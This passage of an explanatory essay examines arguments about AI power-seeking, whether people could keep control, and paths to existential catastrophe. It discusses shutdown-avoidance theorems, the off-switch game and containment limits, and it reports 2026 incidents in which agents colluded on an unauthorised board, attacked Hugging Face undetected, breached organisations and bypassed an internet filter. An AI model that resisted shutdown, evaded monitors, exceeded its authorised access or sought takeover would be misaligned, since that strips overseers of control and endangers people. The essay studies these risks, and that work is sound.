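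"Most" also has a technical meaning. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, as the table does for 10, 5 and 0. "Most reward functions favour survival" means that, in any such list, at least as many entries favour survival as oppose it, with every entry counted equally. They acknowledge that some entries are likelier than others in practice, since designers try to specify good rewards. The 99.9% in the example above is therefore a share of reward assignments. It would be the probability that a real agent avoids shutdown only if the agent's goal were equally likely to be any of them.

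### From perfect agents to trained ones

No real agent chooses perfectly, and few can see the whole state of the world they act in. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents can tend to seek power despite these limits. The result applies to any "retargetable" agent, meaning one that a change in settings can redirect from one kind of outcome to another. These settings can be anything that affects the agent's choices, such as a reward function.

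An agent might have a single setting, a number from one to six, and walk into the ghost only if the number is one. It survives under five of its six settings, even though it isn't trying to maximise anything. More generally, if every setting that leads to death has n variants that lead to survival, and no two deadly settings share a variant, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that walks into the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent isn't retargetable.

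Turner and Tadepalli argue that more capable learning methods tend to be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player collects treasure in a series of rooms. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it look for treasure elsewhere. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If a key in the first room were worth more than the sword, the agent would take the key and stay put. If the two rewards were swapped, it would leave to get the sword.

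If they are right, weak systems' failure to seek power is little evidence that stronger ones won't. An agent that can't work out how to prevent its own shutdown won't prevent it under any reward function, just as DQN stayed in the first room. The tendency would appear only once the agent became capable enough to act on it.

This is a reason to expect that as AI improves, it will seek power because power is useful, but it is not yet a prediction about any actual system. Turner and Tadepalli describe applying their results to advanced AI as speculation, and they list cases where the results are no cause for concern. One is an agent whose goals suit people, such as a robot mapmaker that prevents its own deactivation because its owner wants the map. They also warn that a trained agent may not pursue its reward in new situations, so counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals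 that trained agents will have.

### What counting goals leaves out

Other researchers have since built on this model. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such results bear on existential risk. In a later paper on instrumental convergence, he explains why he thinks the original theorem doesn't show that an AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

Part of his complaint is that the theorem concerns a different stage of the argument. A proof that agents tend to avoid shutdown is a good answer to someone who asks why people wouldn't just switch off a hostile AI system, but it doesn't explain why the system would be hostile. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that perfect agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. Their definition of power doesn't explain hostility either, because an agent that wants to save the whales will also want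 to be in a good position to do so.

This is a fair account of what the theorem proves, although it may understate how much trouble shutdown avoidance could cause. How far an agent would have to go to avoid shutdown depends on what people do. It might defeat a single shutdown command by copying itself to another computer, but to be sure that nobody could ever shut it down, it would need control over everyone who might try. Whether an agent's pursuit of power would be catastrophic depends largely on whether it wants that much certainty, and the theorem doesn't show that it would.

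In Thorstad's best-known example, designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large region of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the region. If the earlier example had two fruits and 98 ways of counting sheep, and each of these 100 outcomes got a different score, the highest score would fall inside Dreamland in 98% of the possible assignments. By the same reasoning that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown, most agents would enter Dreamland.

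Anyone who relies on the theorem must then either accept the conclusion, in which case engineers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling the agents about it, or reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all 98 states are much the same and treat them as it would treat shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it abandons the counting on which the theorem depends, because if 98 states can amount to one, the number of states on each side doesn't predict what an agent will do.

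A better reason to expect many agents to stay out of Dreamland is that they can't achieve their goals there. An agent that wants to make money for its owner would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because it can't make money in either, whether Dreamland offers 98 ways to count sheep or a million. This is Russell's point about the coffee, and the Dreamland example doesn't refute it. But the argument starts from what the agent wants and doesn't depend on the number of states.

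Thorstad also doubts that reassigned goals are relevant to what an agent will do. He imagines himself about to help an old lady across the street. He could instead rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values the four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the outcomes, 18 give a crime the highest value. With a hundred more crimes, the share would exceed 99%. Thorstad would be no more likely to hurt the old lady, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random from the possible assignments. He expects much the same of a superintelligence that is reasonably good at learning values from reasonably good training data.

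The strength of this objection depends on how reliably training produces the intended goal. Turner and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, even for designers who are trying. Errors in training also follow patterns. The key-collecting agent's goal, for example, was very close to the one its trainers intended and nothing like a random rearrangement of it. Only experiments can show whether these patterns make power-seeking more or less likely than a random draw would.

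### Whether taking over keeps options open

An agent that likes to keep its options open still might not want to disempower people. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has formally studied what we can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. Thorstad and Tarsney report that he finds a few aims are convergent, and that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But he does not think this supports the claim that they would seek power in dangerous ways.

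One of his reasons is that disempowering people can close off options as well as open them. An agent that got rid of humanity could no longer trade with people, learn from them, or find out what they would have done next. Another is that an agent can preserve an option without making it as secure as possible. Someone who leaves a spare key with a neighbour keeps the option of getting into her home without hiring a guard for the key.

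The point about interaction seems to be a stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt disempowerment. A system that ruled over people could still trade with them on its own terms, though it would lose any benefits that depend on people being free to refuse. An agent could also value the options that people provide and still decide that those options were not worth leaving people able to switch it off.

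Gallow also worries more generally about the word "power". If it means the ability to pursue one's goals effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful to everyone, but only by definition. Actual bids for power take time and resources, and they can fail. Whether a bid is worthwhile depends on what the agent wants and what else it could be doing. Thorstad takes this to show that an argument for dangerous power-seeking needs more than minimal assumptions about an agent's motives.

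### When almost everything is within reach

Tarsney accepts much of this criticism but thinks the idea of instrumental convergence is partly right. The agents in his model face a series of choices and chance events that lead to a final outcome. They maximise expected utility, meaning they choose the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. To represent ignorance about the agents' goals, he treats those goals as random. Every outcome is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, and any pattern of preferences is possible except indifference between all outcomes.

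He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of results. A result can be a mixture, such as a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of another. If one option allows everything that another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even take some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. So does free information, because an agent can always ignore it.

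Real choices are rarely this clear, since gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. His proof compares two abilities an agent could have over ten possible outcomes. With the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the chance that each of two different agents gets an outcome it wants.

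| Agent | Can strike out one outcome | Can triple the odds of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with anything except one outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Happy with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

The easily satisfied agent wants to be able to veto an outcome, while the demanding one wants to be able to make its favourite outcome more likely. Neither ability is simply more powerful than the other, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing what it wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence might be of limited use for predicting behaviour.

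This problem largely disappears when an agent can gain near-absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that ability could rule out its worst outcome and secure its best one, so both agents in the table would want it. No agent is likely to have absolute power in practice, but being able to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would be almost as attractive.

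How much an agent would risk for such a position depends on how well it expects to do without it. On a scale from 0 for the agent's worst outcome to 1 for its best, suppose that a successful bid for near-absolute power is worth about 1 and a failed one is worth 0, perhaps because people respond by deleting the agent. An agent that expects 0.3 from leaving people in charge will try if its chance of success is above 30%. One that expects 0.9 will wait until its chance is above 90%. If the agent can fail and go back to what it was doing, any chance of success is enough.

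Superintelligence matters here because few other agents would ever have a chance at absolute power. Today, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to it, and those who try usually run great risks and give up other things they value, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that if AI systems also face many strong rivals, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting how they will behave. A system that far outperformed everyone at persuasion, hacking and strategy would have much better odds of gaining such power. The speed of AI progress therefore matters too, because an intelligence explosion could put one system far ahead of all its rivals, whereas slower progress might leave a dozen comparable systems able to block one another.

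An AI system could have near-absolute power without disempowering people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever topping they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any, but only because they are all willing to give way. If people and an AI system want different futures and neither will defer, they can't both have the power to get what they want. So when an agent has most reason to seek power, its success would probably come at humanity's expense, unless its goals already suited people.

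Tarsney's defence has limits, most of which he points out. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he is sceptical of the common argument that any sufficiently capable system must do so. An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, as many people do, and hold back even when power would help it achieve its other goals. If we knew nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to power would be no more likely than an attraction to it. But developers do know something, because they choose the training, and they would presumably try to instil the aversion. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be close to random, but he says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

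People could make the gamble less attractive to an agent by supervising it closely, which would lower its chance of success, or by ensuring that it gets much of what it wants without taking over. Both would help with an agent that has moderate odds. But an agent with a 99% chance of success would hold back for these reasons only if it already expected to get more than 99% of what it wants. With a system that strong, people would be relying on it to have some other objection to taking power, like the one that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks.

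## Could people keep control of it?

A system that seeks power is much less dangerous if people can stop it. Whether they could is hard to discuss, because people call AI "uncontrollable" in at least four senses:

- Not provably safe: nobody can prove in advance that the system will never do serious harm. This is true of nearly all software, including the apps on a phone.
- Not correctable: the system tries to stop people from changing its goals or switching it off. A cat that hates its carrier resists in this way, but it usually ends up inside.
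- Not stoppable: nothing people can do will stop the system.
- Not stoppable at an acceptable cost: people could stop the system, but only by doing something almost as bad as letting it continue, such as cutting off a continent's electricity.

A system can be uncontrollable in one of these senses but not the others. Suppose every hospital came to depend on an AI system that shut down whenever anyone asked. It would be correctable, but switching it off might kill thousands of patients.

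### How much control, and whose

Official definitions of loss of control differ in similar ways. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote two in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report requires systems to be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that a system that cheats on a test arguably already meets the European definition, but not the Safety Report's. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the Safety Report's 2026 edition, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

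Stix and colleagues also tried to grade loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their financial cost. They rated each by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). The ratings suggest three degrees. A deviation does some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

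Both ratings run from 0 to 100 and come from the estimated cost of the scenario:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in cost therefore adds about 7 points. The upper limit for a deviation is $1.4 billion, which scores 62 and is based on a threshold the US government has used for national-level events. A trillion dollars, the damage in Carlsmith's power-seeking premise, scores 81.

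Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to separate them. The scale therefore can't distinguish a two-day blackout that costs $30 billion from a problem that costs the same amount over fifty years because nobody can fix it. The second is much closer to what people mean by losing control. The scale also omits human disempowerment, the subject of Carlsmith's argument, because Stix and colleagues considered its cost too uncertain to estimate. Disempowerment might have no economic cost at all if people lived comfortably forever under machines they could not overrule.

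*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control, without mentioning AI, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control is always relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level of goal. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI lost control of its agents, but humanity did not lose control of its future. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, judges become less able to reach correct verdicts, even though no AI system is running the courts.

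This definition makes it easier to ask who has lost what, and it explains why Chin and colleagues think AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose some control. But it is so broad that it also covers a farmer whose crops fail in a drought. The particular worry about superintelligence is that, unlike a drought, it might hide from people and respond to their plans.

### What computability theory rules out

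*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that the limits of computing make containment impossible in principle. It starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people. If one existed, someone could take any harmless program and write a new one that runs it to the end and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people only if the original finished, so the checker's answer would also show whether the original finishes. Because the original could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

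A perfect checker would have to solve open problems in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742 and still unproved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test the even numbers one by one and launch a missile if it found an exception. The program is dangerous only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who knew for certain whether it was dangerous would have settled the conjecture.

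The proof supports only the claim that AI is not provably safe by a method that has to work on every program. It doesn't rule out checking a particular program. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them all, and in 2016 about 40 programs with just five working states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

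Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment very strictly. They require a strategy that blocks a system when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise, so a single false alarm counts as a failure. A cautious inspector could instead reject every program she couldn't prove harmless. That would exclude many useful programs, but no theorem prevents her from excluding all the dangerous ones.

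In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but show that people can still build systems that provably are. A simple neural network always finishes its calculation, so in principle a computer could test it on every possible input. This is easy with 20 bits of input, which give about a million possibilities, but impractical with 300 bits, which give more possibilities than there are atoms in the observable universe. They therefore prefer to build safety in from the start, for example by replacing every output that breaks a rule with a harmless one. They acknowledge that writing the rule is the hard part, since it has to capture what people want. Running the network in a loop, as an AI agent does, can also remove the guarantee. Their result refutes the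 claim that provably safe AI is impossible, but it does not come close to providing a design for a safe superintelligence.

People can also stop a program without predicting what it will do. Someone who doesn't know whether a calculation will ever finish can still unplug the computer after ten minutes. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities agreed at a conference of AI scientists, distinguishes verification (giving reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification) from control (monitoring the system afterwards and intervening when necessary). Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs with no proof of safety, though they doubt that a superintelligence would leave as much room for error. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence might be able to do, not on computability theory.

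*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) questions part of the mathematics too. Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which covers properties that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. Fox thinks containment depends on how the program works as well. A program could write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving an innocent answer, and anyone watching the memory would have learned the secret. If he is right, Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable.

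Fox still suspects that it isn't, partly because of experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text chat and persuaded the person guarding it to let it out in three of five attempts. These experiments are better evidence for a different worry, that people who are able to keep an AI confined may choose to release it, as those guards did.

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

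Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and author of *On Controllability of AI* (2020), makes a stronger claim, comparing permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract his reasoning from a podcast interview. He argues that control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system modified itself and malicious people interfered with it. He adds that mathematical verification never reaches complete certainty, that a system that modifies itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, and that an existential failure would leave no second chance.

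Most of these premises support the conclusion that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but very few things come with such a guarantee. Yampolskiy's conclusion that people will actually lose control also requires the risk of a fatal failure to stay high enough for long enough. If the risk is 1% every year, the chance of at least one fatal failure in a century is 63%. If it starts at 1% and engineers halve it every year, the total risk never reaches 2%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how engineering and AI progress, and no proof about software can settle that.

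Yann LeCun expects something more like the second case. He thinks developers will improve AI gradually and create countermeasures as they go, such as personal assistants that filter out manipulation by other AI systems. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Koçak and colleagues find that he and Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

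Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to prove the point about self-modification mathematically. He argues that no algorithm can determine, for every currently safe system, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He also argues that a second AI could not reliably supervise the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need its own supervisor.

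But he accepts that people could verify one fixed system at one moment. So they could forbid a system to modify itself and check each new version before running it. This would be slow, and a competitor might skip it. He thinks such restrictions give up some of the generality that makes the system valuable. His argument is a good reason to expect a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but not to think people will be unable to switch the system off.

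### When a machine would accept an off switch

A system that needs to keep running to achieve its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, as in Russell's coffee example. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a robot that would not resist. Its goal is to do whatever is best for a particular human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

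Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the human always knows which is true and chooses correctly, the robot's options are worth:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human has information the robot lacks and allows the action only when it is good. The robot doesn't need to value obedience to let the human decide.

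Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × (−20) × p, or 6 − 14p. This falls below zero when p is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. A robot with so little confidence in its human would switch itself off, because acting would still be worth −2.

The result is more worrying when the robot is confident that the action is good. The table keeps the payoffs the same and changes only that confidence.

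| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a reliable human | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring | What it does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without permission |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without permission |

A robot that is certain its action is good has no incentive to defer to a human, because the human's decision gives it no new information. A reliable human would approve the action anyway, so the robot gains nothing by asking. If the human might mistakenly reject the action, asking is worse than acting.

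Sometimes a machine should overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not be able to switch the car off. A superintelligence might regard adults much as we regard the toddler. As it learned more about people, it would probably become surer of what they wanted and notice more of their mistakes, and both would weaken its reason to defer to them. Designers could make it less certain of what people want than its evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

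The game also assumes most of what alignment is meant to achieve, because the robot already wants what is best for the human. A robot that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to care whether its owner approved. Even a well-meaning robot might disable the switch, find out what the human wants in some other way, and only then decide whether to act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that when the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't, giving either one more information can make the AI defer either more or less, so keeping both better informed is not a reliable way to make the AI accept its off switch.

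### The shutdown problem

A more general version of the question drops the assumption that the machine aims to help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can safely switch off, that neither blocks nor forces the use of the switch, and that otherwise pursues its goals effectively. The difficulty is getting all of these properties in one agent, since a machine that does nothing would never resist being switched off but would also be useless.

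An obvious idea is to make the agent indifferent to being switched off. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains why this is hard. He proves three theorems showing that agents that meet some harmless-seeming conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or try to get it pressed, even when doing so sets back their other goals.

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot is exactly indifferent between shutting down after 3 deliveries and carrying on to make 10. It prefers 11 deliveries to 10, and 10 to 9. If it ranks all outcomes consistently, it must also prefer carrying on to make 11 to shutting down after 3. On a day when it could make 11, it therefore has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. By the same reasoning, it has a reason to press the button itself if it could make only 9.

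Thornley also shows that more patient agents will give up more to interfere with the button. Suppose an agent values each day's work half as much as the previous day's. All its work after today is then worth one day's work to it, so it would give up no more than that to avoid a shutdown tonight. If it instead values each day's work 99% as much as the previous day's, its future work is worth 99 days' work. Companies want agents that can carry out long projects, so they have a reason to build patient ones.

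The theorems do not rule out agents that accept shutdown, because an agent might not rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, even if one of them includes an extra delivery. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the shutdown problem supports fears of existential catastrophe only with substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that the proposed remedies considerably reduce an agent's performance.

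That criticism seems right about the theorems. A robot that would sacrifice one delivery to protect its button may be hard to correct, but it is far from impossible to stop. In experiments reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that some leading language models resist shutdown when they have unfinished work. People could still cut the power to the computers those models ran on.

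### Whether ordinary institutions are enough

The argument that people could not stop a superintelligence depends mostly on how much cleverer and faster than people it might be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off an advanced AI system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program, at Go. If a system worked 50 times as fast as people, a two-hour emergency meeting would give it the equivalent of 100 hours to prepare. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control might happen faster than people can make decisions. A hostile system that people had contained might also have left dormant copies on other computers, ready to restart once people were less watchful.

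Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that controlling AI does not depend on outwitting it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They expect people to control AI much as they control other risky technologies, through regulation, audits, monitoring, limits on access, and fail-safes. They also want societies to become more resilient, so that failures do less damage. In their view, organisations adopt new technology slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves decades to learn.

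This is a good reply to the Go comparison, because both players in Go start with the same resources, whereas people start with the chips, the electricity and the armies. A brilliant new employee without access to the company's bank account can't empty it by intelligence alone. But she might persuade someone who has access, or do her job so well that her manager gives her the password.

Stix and colleagues also recommend giving an AI system only the access it needs for its task, but they doubt that people will keep doing so. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into more important settings with wider permissions. Eventually some systems would have enough access for a malfunction or a misaligned goal to cause a loss of control, and they think it highly likely that society will face that threat at some point. Barrett and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which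 people stop exercising oversight even though AI does nothing to undermine it. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would be hard to defeat while people maintained them, but people might abandon them for convenience. An intelligence explosion would also leave institutions much less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

AI's dependence on physical infrastructure gives people a last resort. Gruetzemacher points out that to operate worldwide, an AI system would need data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. People could stop it by shutting these down, but the most drastic measures he considers would themselves cause catastrophic damage. Losing electricity could directly threaten billions of lives. People might therefore be able to stop a superintelligence but decide not to because doing so would cause too much harm.

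Backup systems could lower the cost of a shutdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that shutting down the world's data centres would cost $5 trillion, and that a government sees a 10% chance that an AI system is about to do $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 trillion, so the government waits. If backup systems had reduced the cost of a shutdown to $1 trillion, it would act, even though the AI system was just as powerful. The calculation would be very different if the danger included human extinction, but a government would still be more willing to act on weak evidence if a shutdown cost less. This is a strong argument for the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it holds even if they are wrong about how fast AI will improve.

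### Three cases from 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

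According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI discovered only on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI was the company best placed to stop the agents, but for nine days after the attack began it didn't know it needed to. This serious monitoring failure shows that a large group of agents can evade the limits people set for them. OpenAI did regain control, but that is weak evidence of how people would fare against a system that expected to be caught and had prepared for it.

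On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

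This happened because Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so it is not evidence that the models could have escaped from a properly sealed environment. But limits on access protect people only if someone sets them up correctly, and here a company that specialises in AI safety did not. The damage was presumably far below $1.4 billion, the threshold for what Stix and colleagues call "bounded loss of control".

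OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the sort of control that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, since a company tested its product, found a fault and gave up the launch despite commercial pressure.

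Cancelling a launch, however, would not have prevented the July break-ins, because they happened during tests. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run as well, but two months after the Hugging Face attack it still could not reliably keep its agents within the limits it had set.

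## Would losing control be an existential catastrophe?

OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026, and nobody died. Losing control of a superintelligence could be far worse, depending on what the system does next and whether people can recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, follows possible failures step by step and considers what could stop each one. It argues that every step needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI system can escape does not show that the damage will spread, and people might rebuild even after damage on a huge scale.

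| Outcome | What has to happen after people lose control |
|---|---|
| Contained accident | Somebody finds a way to stop the system before it does much damage |
| Recoverable disaster | The damage spreads widely, but enough people, skills and institutions survive to regain control and rebuild |
| Permanent disempowerment | People survive, but every realistic way of regaining influence over their future disappears |
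| Extinction | Everyone dies, including people in remote places |

Only the last two are existential catastrophes. The October analysis adds a permanent collapse of civilisation, in which people survive but can never restore a society with much of a future. Survivors wouldn't have to recreate today's governments or technology to count as having recovered. The analysis gives no probability for any of these outcomes.

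Extinction usually requires much more than disempowerment. To rule the world, a system has to defeat or sideline the people who could stop it, but to end humanity it also has to kill people who were never a threat, such as those living on remote islands. Someone could therefore consistently put the chance of disempowerment at 10% and the chance of extinction at 2%.

### Why a system might kill everyone

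*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* retells Bostrom's story of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or to turn their bodies into paperclips. The second motive is much weaker, because all the people in the world weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly a sixth of the iron ore mined in a year. The machine would gain more from the resources people use. Farming alone takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and the machine could cover that land with solar panels.

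People are the greatest obstacle to a superintelligence early on, while they can still cut its power or build a rival. Once it had disarmed them, it would have less reason to kill them. But they could rearm, and if it sought near-certainty that they never would, it might kill everyone able to try.

A machine could also kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Minsky imagined one that turns the planet into computers to prove a theorem. People would starve because it had taken the land that grows their food. This would require industry on a far larger scale than today's, so the danger comes mainly from a system that has already been in control for some time.

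### Why it might let people live

Today's AI depends on people to run power stations, mine metals and replace broken chips, so a system that killed them would soon stop working. This objection gets less attention than it deserves. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure or how people and institutions might act.

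A superintelligence's dependence on human labour would protect people only while it lasted, though, and companies are trying to replace that labour with robots and automated factories. The system could wait for them to succeed. Until then, it would need people to work but wouldn't need them to be free, just as slave owners depended on the people they enslaved without sharing power with them. The objection is a good reason to doubt that extinction would quickly follow a takeover, but it gives little reason to expect that people would regain control.

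The system might also gain more from trading with people than from killing them. Economists have long argued that two parties can both benefit from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can design 100 chips or carry out 100 repairs, while a person can design one chip or carry out 10 repairs. For each repair, the AI system gives up one chip design, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. If the AI system trades 5 designs for 10 repairs, it ends up with 5 more designs than if it had done the repairs itself, and the person gains too.

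This calculation compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with taking the other's resources. If the land and electricity that support this person would let the AI system produce 50 extra designs an hour, it would gain more by taking them than by trading. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but most farmers no longer found them worth the feed. Trade protects people who can defend their property, which people who had lost control might not be able to do.

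The system might also care about people a little. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that had spread across the solar system could leave the planet alone and give up almost nothing. Even a faint preference for keeping people alive might then be enough. In its first years, however, the machine would have only Earth to work with, and sparing people would mean giving up a large share of its resources. The kind of preference would also matter. Someone mildly fond of tigers may be satisfied with a few in a zoo. A system with the same attitude to people might keep several thousand alive, which would prevent extinction but little of the other harm.

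### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, studied whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They didn't consider whether AI would want to kill people, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

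They examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Firing all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads would be cataclysmic, but people live in too many places for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.

They took pandemics more seriously. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every two million. Communities would also isolate themselves, so an AI system would have to find another way to reach them. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not establish that a pandemic was a likely extinction risk,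 but they could not rule it out either.

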